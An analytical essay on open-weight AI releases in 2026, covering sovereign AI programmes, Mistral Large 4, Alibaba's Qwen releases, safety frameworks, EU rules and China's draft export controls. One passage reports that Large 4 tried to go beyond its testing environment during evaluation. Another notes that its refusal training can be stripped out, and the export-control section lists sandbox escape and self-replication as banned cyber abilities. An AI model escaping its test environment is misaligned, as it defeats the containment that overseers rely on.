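Politicians in both the United States and China already compare the two countries' approaches to AI. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Χουάνγκ (Nvidia): Υπέρ των ανοιχτών μοντέλων στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) discusses Huang's letter alongside a speech a week earlier in which Xi presented China as the champion of access and indirectly criticised the American approach. Five Democratic senators want permanent testing of the most advanced American models, but they warned against restricting those models case by case while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and easier to get.

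The argument that a rival will publish anyway is weakest for the leading developer. If American laboratories lead by six to twelve months, an American company that released the weights of a dangerous flagship model would be the first to do so, and defenders would lose those months to prepare. The leading American companies have so far kept their strongest models closed. But Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark about six months after launching the original as a closed model, and if it follows the same pattern with Muse Wonder, it will face a harder decision about releasing weights in 2027.

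## National champions, state-funded models and start-ups without safety frameworks

After the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) concluded that access to the best models now depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Washington. A government that dislikes this dependence can fund its own model or support a local company that makes one. Such programmes, known as sovereign AI, aim to put models, data and computing power under the state's control. Developers in France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Switzerland have published model weights.

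### Why a smaller state funds a model and gives it away

In August, Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's vice minister of science, gave independence as the main reason. According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, he said countries were starting to control exports of powerful models and that South Korea needed its own for national security and economic sovereignty.

As in China's case, independence is a reason to build a model, but not to publish it. Governments and companies give other reasons for publishing:

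- **Public money.** Taxpayers who fund a model can reasonably expect to use it. SK Telecom (2025), one of the companies in the Korean programme, presented its model as a step towards AI as a public good.
- **Language.** American laboratories earn little from small languages. Switzerland's Apertus model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Because the weights are public, a Romansh publisher can adapt the model without anyone's permission.
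- **Prestige.** Korean officials want their country to become an alternative to the United States and China, UDN's *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項* reports. Hugging Face has offered to help promote the Korean models abroad.

A state can support its language and give the public access to AI without a model that can break into hardened computers. It might need such a model to be independent, since a government that fears cyberattacks wants the strongest tools it can get. But that government would also have a good reason to keep those tools away from its enemies.

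A government should be more careful than a company because it cares about harm to its citizens, but a small country has only a small share of the world's people. Its share of the expected harm, *s* in the inequality G > s × H, is therefore small. If harm were spread evenly over the world's population, Switzerland would bear about 0.1% of it, South Korea 0.6%, France 0.8% and India almost 18%. A purely self-interested Swiss government would ignore about 99.9% of the harm, even if it gave full weight to the harm to its own people. Real governments also care about their allies and reputation, which raises *s* somewhat.

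### Mistral and the release of Large 4

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of open models. Private investors own most of it, but it plays the role of a national champion. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's newer chips, so it is much easier to run than Kimi K3. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, an attacker would pay $12 an hour to run it.

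The licence allows companies to use and fine-tune the model, but anyone who wants to sell access needs a separate contract with Mistral. The model's predecessor came with the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral has moved in the same direction as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Mistral markets Large 4 for cyber defence and calls it the strongest open model for that work, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching real memory bugs, level with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. But on a broader cyber index that Mistral cites, Large 4 scored 51%, behind MiMo at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%.

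Mistral also compares Large 4 with closed models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Large 4 solved 93% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do parts of the work. The result shows that Large 4 is more willing to hack than these models, but not that it is more capable. Mistral sees this willingness as an advantage because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it.

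As precautions, Mistral held the weights back until security tests were complete and gave government authorities and outside experts a less restricted version to test. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It offers a specialised version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense.

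The main safeguard in the published version of Mistral's Large 4 is its training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone who downloads the model can remove. Mistral reports that it refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 51% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

It is unclear what test result would have stopped the release. Mistral's leaders don't seem to expect a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings about human extinction as self-serving. According to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Stock told reporters that he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist". He also acknowledged that nobody can restrict access to a model once it is released.

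### South Korea's competition for a national model

South Korea runs its programme as an elimination contest. Five teams, each led by a company, began in 2025 with government money, data and chips. A Korean blogger, naakjii, puts the budget at 157.6 billion won for computing and 62.8 billion for data, roughly $150 million in total. DeepSeek raised about a hundred times as much in its October funding round. The blogger also says the programme aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models and to release the results as open source in the first half of 2026.

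The four teams in the second round put their models on Hugging Face around the start of August (Kim and Yoon, 2026, *Dopamo’s 4th Round*). The largest, SK Telecom's A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. In January, the best Korean model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, and the best model in the world scored 51. By August, the scores were 47 and 63 (이, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*). A Korean model would have needed about 60 to meet the 95% goal.

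The government then eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies, whose model had the best score, 47. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the remaining teams were Upstage, whose model scored 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research with 31. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the evaluation, and experts and ordinary users awarded the rest. Judges found Motif's model less useful in practice, and the company filed an objection.

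This makes a dangerous release from the programme less likely in the near future. The judges rewarded Upstage for connecting its model to a popular web portal and working with a Korean chip company, neither of which brings a model closer to a dangerous-capability threshold. Government support is also modest, rising from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000.

The government plans to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026, according to Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*. Ryu has said ministries are discussing a new kind of support for a top-tier Korean model. If they agree to spend billions, the next model could be far more capable, and they would have to decide whether the promise of openness still covers it.

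### The Emirates, India and Switzerland

Abu Dhabi has three important developers. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body, publishes the Falcon models. MBZUAI, a university, publishes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. G42, a technology company close to the government, helped MBZUAI release the first K2 Think model in 2025.

India's government approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024. Some of the money pays for computing power for start-ups such as Sarvam, which published a model with 105 billion parameters in 2026. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus with public money. They also released the training code and methods for rebuilding the dataset, so Apertus is much closer to real open source than Large 4.

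| Developer | Main funder | Open release | Licence | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Private investors | Large 4, about 1 trillion parameters, October 2026 | Modified MIT, with a contract for hosts | None by June 2026 |
| TII, Emirates | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon-H1, 34 billion, 2025 | Based on Apache 2.0, with rules on use | None by December 2025 |
| MBZUAI, Emirates | Abu Dhabi government | K2 Think V2, 70 billion, January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Did not sign the Seoul commitments; its partner G42 has a framework |
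| Korean programme | Companies, with state money and chips | A.X K2, 688 billion, summer 2026 | Varies by team | The three remaining lead companies did not sign |
| Sarvam, India | Private investors, with state-funded computing | Sarvam 105B, 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Did not sign |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public universities | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Did not sign |

### What developers promised in Seoul

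Sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Twelve of the twenty companies published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 version of METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that hadn't: Mistral, TII, Inflection AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. All except Inflection are known for releasing open-weight models. A framework is more burdensome for open-weight developers because they can't rely on server filters to meet its thresholds.

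The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published safety framework on 3 June 2026, although Mistral had promised one. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, and Mistral came last. Mistral's overall grade is open to dispute, because the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and the index's evidence predates Large 4.

G42 and the Korean internet company Naver are the exceptions. G42 wrote its framework with SaferAI, a French non-profit whose founder describes the collaboration in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requires stronger protection against theft of the weights as a model becomes more dangerous. Published weights can't be protected from theft, so the framework in effect sets a level of danger at which G42 would have to withhold them. But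 it doesn't bind TII or MBZUAI, which have ties to the same government as G42.

Naver's framework no longer affects the Korean programme, because judges eliminated Naver's team in the first round. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage never signed the Seoul commitments. They may still have internal rules, and the judges praised LG's approach to managing AI risks. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires risk management for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a very high threshold for teams with about 1,000 chips.

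Even a published framework guarantees little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks, and the median was about 18%. It criticizes vague promises for making it hard to predict what a company will do or to check whether it kept them. Mistral, for example, could publish a framework that would have allowed the release of Large 4.

### What European law requires of open models

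Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still follow the Act's copyright rules and summarise the model's training data.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's safety section likewise covers only models with systemic risk, including those released under an open licence.

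Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. The Swiss model is below the limit:

- Apertus: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Large 4 reaches 10²⁵ operations at 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 52 billion) = about 32 trillion tokens.

Large 4's training compute can be estimated from the number of chips as well as the number of tokens. If each of Mistral's 3,800 chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible but assumed rate, the company would reach the limit in about 30 days, or two months at half that speed. Large models often train for longer than that, so Large 4 is probably above the limit. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't give the model's classification.

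Mistral may not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under European Commission guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if some users need a separate commercial contract, and Large 4's licence requires one for companies that sell access to the model.

Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. None of the Emirati, Korean, Indian or Swiss developers in the table was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. The Act still applies to them if they offer a model in the EU, but they can comply in another way.

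For a model with systemic risk, the code comes close to requiring a dangerous-capability threshold. CSET explains that the developer has to define measurable risk levels in advance, based on what a model can do, and may release the model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and although it can't move the levels just before a release, it could set them too high from the start. The developer may also share its framework with regulators without publishing all of it, so Mistral could have one that outsiders haven't seen.

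The code also expects developers to watch for risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer can't do this for copies on other people's machines. Regulators could reasonably conclude that an open model needs a larger safety margin before release, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't help them decide how large. The chairs of the code warn in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to consider raising it or adding measures of ability.

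### Start-ups that sell openness

A start-up whose main attraction is openness has much more to lose by withholding its flagship model's weights than Meta, which can still sell advertising, or Alibaba, which can still sell cloud computing.

Reflection AI is the clearest American example. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and in October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion to build open frontier models in the United States. If Reflection closed its models, it would compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have better models and far more money.

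Suppose investors would cut Reflection's $8 billion valuation by 20% if it stopped publishing models, and that publishing a dangerous model had a 0.1% chance of destroying the company (the 20% and 0.1% are invented).

- Cost of stopping: 20% × $8 billion = $1.6 billion.
- Expected cost of publishing: 0.1% × $8 billion = $8 million.

The cost of stopping is 200 times as high, regardless of the company's size. The risk of ruin would have to reach 20% before it outweighed that loss. The owners might still refuse to publish on moral grounds, but their financial interest strongly favors publishing.

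The smaller Chinese companies are in a less extreme position. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai already sell access to their own models, but if they kept the weights private, they could lose foreign users who won't send data to China.

A start-up has other options, so the 20% loss in the example looks high for some companies. It could publish a version without the dangerous skills and license the full one to customers it has checked, much as Mistral does with its specialised cyber model. It could also deliver weights privately to a bank or a ministry. These customers would keep control of their data, and the start-up could still call its product sovereign AI. Restricting the full model to selected customers suits Mistral, which sells to large organisations, better than it suits a company that relies on unknown programmers to discover its model.

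Investors who backed a laboratory because it was open may insist that it stay open, while those who want profits may prefer that it sell access to its best model rather than release it. Mistral kept some of its stronger models closed in 2025 and still kept its reputation for openness, so investors and customers apparently tolerate exceptions.

### Who could reach a threshold soon

Of these developers, Mistral is the closest to dangerous-capability thresholds. Its Large 4 model is near the best Chinese open models on cyber tests, and some customers already use it to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Large 4 could plausibly be at OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, but Mistral hasn't shown that it comes near "Critical".

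G42 may have the hardware to train a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, since Abu Dhabi is building some of the world's largest data centres. But G42 depends on American permission to import advanced chips, which gives Washington a way to object to a dangerous release. TII and MBZUAI have published much smaller models. To reach a threshold, the Korean teams would need the larger programme that Ryu described. Sarvam and the Swiss universities are unlikely to reach one soon with models trained from scratch.

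Reflection also seems to be well behind. Its Beam 1.0 model scored 34% on the cyber index in Mistral's comparison and 3% on a test of coding in a terminal, where Large 4 scored 41%. Mistral chose the tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

These judgements assume that each developer trains its own base model. A developer that downloads a strong base model can skip the most expensive stage of training. MBZUAI built its first K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Sarvam built an earlier model on one of Mistral's. Fine-tuning a copy of Kimi K3 would give either developer a far more capable model than any it has trained itself.

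Further training can make such a copy much more capable. Mistral raised its Large 4 model's score on the terminal test from 28% to 41% with only three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A start-up with enough chips could do the same with someone else's model. If the best public model is just below a threshold, this training may be enough to push a copy past it. Distillation from a stronger closed model could also help.

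European law is weaker here. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A start-up could give the model short, intensive training in hacking with a small fraction of that and never become responsible for the model's systemic risks.

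National pride discourages state programmes from building on another developer's weights, since a government that wants independence from China gains little prestige from a renamed Chinese model. Korean judges eliminated Naver partly because its model used a component from Qwen, and both MBZUAI and Sarvam later trained their own base models. Start-ups don't have this constraint, and Cursor did well with a product built on Kimi. The first small developer to publish a model above a threshold is therefore more likely to be a start-up that improved someone else's weights than a state programme that trained its own.

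## The view that revenue will close the best models first

A start-up can improve another company's flagship model only if a richer developer keeps releasing its own. In April 2026, ChinaTalk predicted that China's leading developers would largely stop. It argued that training is expensive and that Chinese companies, which have far less money than American ones, can no longer afford to give away the product customers would pay most for. If ChinaTalk is right, dangerous models may stay closed as a side effect, because the most dangerous model is usually also the newest and most valuable.

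### The money problem

According to ChinaTalk, Masayoshi Son, who helped launch Alibaba with $20 million, has since put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. ChinaTalk accepts that small open models help a company find customers abroad, but doesn't expect those models to pay for data centres that draw a gigawatt of power.

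Thorbecke notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have both gone public and now also face pressure from shareholders. She sees charging for closed models as one way out of China's price war.

Even Alibaba, which has a large shopping business to draw on, is spending faster than it earns. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* give these figures for the quarter to September 2026:

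| Item | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue from AI products | 17.9 |
| Operating profit of the cloud division (adjusted) | 8.8 |
| Operating loss of the division for AI labs and apps (adjusted) | 10.5 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −34.5 |

The cloud division's profit didn't cover the loss on labs and apps, and capital spending was 2.8 times the revenue from AI products. On the November earnings call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said computing power would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028. He expects cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

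Alibaba needs income, but it could earn that income without closing its models, since a popular open model can bring in cloud customers. Exame notes that Alibaba's accounts don't show how much each model earned, so outsiders can't tell whether the company makes more from exclusive access to its best model or from the cloud business that its free models attract.

The shortage of chips also has mixed effects on the incentive to publish weights. If 150 companies want a model and its developer has the chips to serve only 100, publishing the weights lets other hosts serve the remaining 50 at no loss to the developer. But those hosts also compete for the first 100 customers, so the developer can't charge those customers as much.

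The funding gap has also narrowed since April. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both raised billions of dollars while publishing their best models, which is surprising given ChinaTalk's argument.

### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba is the best test of the prediction because it has alternated between releasing and withholding the weights of its best models. The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company published the weights of Qwen3-235B, which it called its flagship. Alibaba had already started a closed line, called Max, that January.

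| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | Open |
| Around 1 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni and an image model | Closed |
| 17 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| Before mid-July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B | Open, though Max lost some features |
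| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

Alibaba had already kept the weights of earlier Max models closed before it released Qwen3-Max, which Jordamøn describes as its first major model without open weights. The change was therefore less sudden than that description suggests. Alibaba also stopped releasing the weights of its newest video models, starting with WAN 2.5, and then launched three more closed models outside the Max line within three days in spring 2026.

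Alibaba said at the time that it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Jordamøn gives a financial explanation for this policy: Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years, and raised its cloud storage prices by up to 34% in March.

Commercial motives do seem to explain these steps. Beijing hadn't yet proposed its export rules, and Alibaba's releases look like an ordinary sales plan in which developers could try the free model and then pay for the larger one. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reports that the closed preview came three days after the small open model.

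### Why a flagship came out in August

On 19 July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights soon, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 three days earlier and had also promised open weights.

Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, interprets the decision as putting influence ahead of profit. In her account, DeepSeek and others had shown that cheap open models win market share, and Alibaba wanted a stronger position among developers of AI agents. This is a journalist's interpretation, and she doesn't quote Alibaba giving this reason, but it fits the timing.

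K3 probably also made a closed Qwen3.8-Max less valuable, because Alibaba would have been selling exclusive access to a model slightly weaker than one anybody could download. K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A rival's release can make publishing a model more profitable than keeping it closed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Alibaba earns $300 million from exclusive access to its flagship model, while publishing it would bring in $200 million of extra cloud business. When a rival publishes an equally good model, the exclusive income falls to $100 million. The rival's model also attracts some of the same developers, which reduces the gain from publishing to, say, $150 million.

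- Before the rival's release: $200 million − $300 million = −$100 million, so Alibaba keeps the model closed.
- After it: $150 million − $100 million = +$50 million, so Alibaba publishes.

Alibaba's costs are the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on costs misses the change. This is roughly what happened to ChinaTalk's forecast. In April it wrote that even a spectacular open release from DeepSeek wouldn't change the business reality for other laboratories. Alibaba published its flagship four months later, the same month it announced a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing.

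Alibaba may have promised open weights partly for political reasons. It presented the model at the conference in Shanghai where Xi had just praised open source, and the promise was an easy way to please officials.

Alibaba's August release of Qwen3.8-Max was still only partly open, designed to protect some of the company's income. The downloadable version handles only text, while paying API customers can also give the model images and video and use its full million-token context window. The licence also requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $50 million a year by selling access to the model or coding assistants built on it.

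### Why the next flagship stayed closed

Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max only through its own services. Alibaba promised smaller open models "soon" in its press release, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), which reports no reason for withholding the largest model's weights.

By its own account, Alibaba has little safety reason to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private. World Journal's *阿里巴巴發布新一代AI模型Qwen4-Max* reports that, according to the company, its security experts hadn't found the model capable of causing large-scale cyber harm, and it had removed training material that would improve attacks while keeping material useful for defence. Alibaba's internal evaluations also found no evidence that the model gives users significant help with dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The company might be less confident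 than it sounds, or want to keep its filters in place as a precaution, but it hasn't given either as the reason.

Regulation is a more plausible explanation. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November, connect the closure with China's October draft of new export rules, which could restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Despite the draft, Alibaba sells foreign customers access to Qwen4-Max from data centres in Singapore and Virginia. But if the final rules cover the model, Alibaba can switch that service off, whereas it could never recall released weights.

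The business explanation also fits, though Alibaba hasn't used its exclusive control to raise prices. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than the $6 charged for Qwen3.8-Max. It also uses 25% fewer parameters for each token, 71 billion instead of 95 billion, so Alibaba seems to have passed its savings on to customers. Alibaba benefits because nobody else can host the model, so every customer has to use its servers, where it can sell them other services.

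The November decision fits both revenue and regulation as explanations, but Alibaba closed its earlier Max models before any draft rules existed. Counting from the first in January 2025, it has withheld five of six Max versions. The August release looks like an exception, and revenue explains the overall pattern better. If Beijing drops the restriction on world-leading models and Alibaba still doesn't publish Qwen4-Max or a successor, that will be clearer evidence that regulation wasn't the reason.

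ChinaTalk's forecast has therefore been fairly accurate about Alibaba but inaccurate about the other leading Chinese developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all published flagship models in July and August, and Z.ai did so as a listed company.

### How other companies divide their models

ChinaTalk's other example was Z.ai, which had just announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. But on 14 August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the index used for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai published the weights after security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Z.ai kept one commercial product closed without giving up open flagships, so a single closed model isn't good evidence that its developer is abandoning open releases.

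Google keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and releases the weights of much smaller models called Gemma. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's own comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Gemma 4-31B scored 52.0 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 73.4. Google's open models can therefore be well behind the best small Chinese ones, which makes them less useful to attackers but also less attractive to other users.

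xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divides its models by age. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after that generation first came out, when it was already selling Grok 4. Meta's release of Muse Spark, after about six months as a closed model, was similar but faster.

All these policies are forms of tiered release. ChinaTalk's commercial argument is compatible with them, and Thorbecke expected Chinese companies to settle on a mix of open and closed models instead of abandoning open ones. A company can publish the models it no longer expects to sell at a high price and use them to advertise the rest.

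### Whether tiering keeps dangerous abilities closed

Tiered release sorts models by market value, which isn't the same as danger. For example, Alibaba withheld Qwen3.8-Max's ability to process images, which matters for office work and design, but released its ability to write and analyse code, which matters most for hacking. A small model trained intensively on virology might earn almost nothing and be very dangerous, and a company that sorts by size would publish it.

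A policy based on danger would measure each risk separately. DeepSeek promised to do this in December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

General ability raises both a model's market value and its danger, so a company that keeps its newest flagship private also keeps many dangerous abilities private until its open models catch up. Alibaba's releases allow a rough measurement of how long that takes.

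| Closed flagship | Later open model | Test | Closed score | Open score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | Using tools as an agent | 74.8 | 86.7 | About 5 months |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, April 2026 | Fixing software bugs | 69.6 | 73.4 | About 7 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, after 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | General index | 47 | 52 | Under 4 months |

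The Qwen3-Max scores come from The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*, and the February score comes from its *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. The first two comparisons rely on Alibaba's own results, which may come from slightly different test conditions. The third is independent because Artificial Analysis tested both models. All three comparisons give upper limits on the delay, because each open model, when released, had already passed the closed one.

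In the second comparison, Alibaba matched its closed flagship, Qwen3-Max, on this test in seven months with a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, and the open model has 35 billion, less than a twenty-eighth as many.

Small models catch up partly because developers train them better. Alibaba credits much of Qwen3.5's improvement to larger and more varied reinforcement learning. Companies also distill their flagship models into smaller ones, and DeepLearning.AI's article describes Qwen3.8-27B as a model made this way. A company can therefore use a closed flagship to help train the open model that replaces it.

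Smaller models also remove much of the hardware barrier. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of the old 235-billion-parameter flagship take up 117.5 gigabytes. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reports that a 35-billion-parameter model outperformed it within a year. The smaller model's weights take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that a compressed version of the model from December 2026 can also run on a single card, and that it beats Qwen3.8-27B on most tests. Qwen3.8-27B had outscored the closed flagship from earlier in the year.

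General scores may overstate how quickly dangerous abilities spread. A small model can't store as many facts as a large one, so small models might become good at coding before they have detailed knowledge of pathogens. Alibaba says it now removes attack material from its training data, which could also widen the gap between general scores and dangerous abilities. But anyone who downloads a small model can give it a library of papers to search, or train it on the material Alibaba left out.

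A delay of four to seven months gives software companies time to find and fix flaws, but it helps much less against a new pathogen.

Suppose a closed Qwen flagship reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in March 2027. If Alibaba's smaller models kept catching up at the same speed, an open one would reach the same general ability between July and October. Revenue would give Alibaba little reason to withhold the open model, because the company would by then be selling a newer flagship. Customers would pay very little for the old flagship's abilities, although an attacker could still use them.

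## The view that Beijing will restrict releases

Even if Alibaba would profit from publishing a dangerous model, the Chinese government could forbid it. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export rules that would cover the weights of the country's most advanced models.

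The meetings were probably part of the preparation for these rules. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) summarises an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV. According to that account, officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading AI companies. Two lawyers quoted there compared the published draft with one from a few months earlier. They say the ministries kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry advanced and adopted several of the companies' suggestions. Some companies that publish weights therefore probably had a say in the rules for publishing them.

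### What is already in force

The proposal, Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. Companies can't export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export restricted ones (Xinhua, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*). Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), lists six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

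These bans and licences are still a proposal. The ministries took comments until 15 November, according to ITHome's summary of the announcement. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a draft in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

A separate duty to register exports has applied since 16 October. A company must file a form before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other situations, and the duty also covers exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to National Law Review (2026), registration is only a filing, so exports can go ahead without officials' approval.

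Publishing weights seems to count as licensing, since an open licence gives permission to users in every country. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with temporary registration, and suggests Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

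DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The whole process took six days at most. But Yuyuan Tantian didn't name what they released. DeepSeek's release was probably DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently, which it published on 20 October. Quick handling of efficiency software is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that can break into hardened computers.

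### What the draft would ban

The ban that matters most for open weights covers AI with strong offensive cyber abilities. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists these as writing and running malicious code with a high success rate, evading cyber defences, escaping from isolated test environments and self-replicating. The ban has no exception for open-source releases, so publishing such a model's weights for the first time would be illegal. That makes the ban the closest thing in the draft to a dangerous-capability threshold.

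It's less clear which models the ban covers. The ministry refers to technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, which sounds like a specialised tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the conditions in this group of bans refer to critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that it may matter whether a technology is mainly intended for such targets. Moonshot didn't build Kimi K3 for that purpose. The ban could cover some of next year's flagships if regulators judge models by their capabilities, but it will cover hardly any if they go by intended use.

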